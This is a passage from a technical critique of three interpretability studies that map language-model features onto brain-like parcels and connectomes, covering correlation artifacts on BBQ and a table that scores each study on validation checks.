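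Some of the correlations look unreliable. On BBQ, the largest differences between fair and biased answers are around 8.7 on the Fisher scale, which stretches correlations close to 1 and −1. A difference that large requires some correlations above 0.999 or below −0.999. Very short answers could produce them, because any two parcels whose activity changes have a correlation of exactly 1 or −1 over two tokens.

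By Sun and colleagues' own description, NeuroCogMap is a functional map. They write that cortical maps divide continuous tissue into regions, whereas their parcels are "non-spatial sets of latent features grouped primarily by functional response similarity". They say they compare models with brains at the level of functional organisation and don't claim that the two share mechanisms. Only their term "structural connectome" goes beyond what the method can show.

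| Check | Li and colleagues: lobes | Deng and Jin: connectome | Sun and colleagues: NeuroCogMap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model or data | Not attempted. The baselines randomise labels and directions but not the model. | The abstract mentions no randomised model. | Partly passes. Descriptions work on new datasets, but there is no randomised model. |
| Complete and repeatable | Partly passes. Five measures give the code lobe, all in one dictionary. | Partly passes. Two models have similar network properties. | Partly passes on repeatability, with 16 clustering settings but no new random starts. Incomplete by design. |
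| Agreement with the weights | Not attempted. | Fails within layers, where the links are co-activations. Some features may match neurons. | Fails. The connectome averages dictionary directions and omits paths through attention and MLPs. |
| Effects of intervention | Not attempted. | The abstract mentions none. | Partly passes. Steering changes behavior, but the controls are weak and suppression isn't ablation. |
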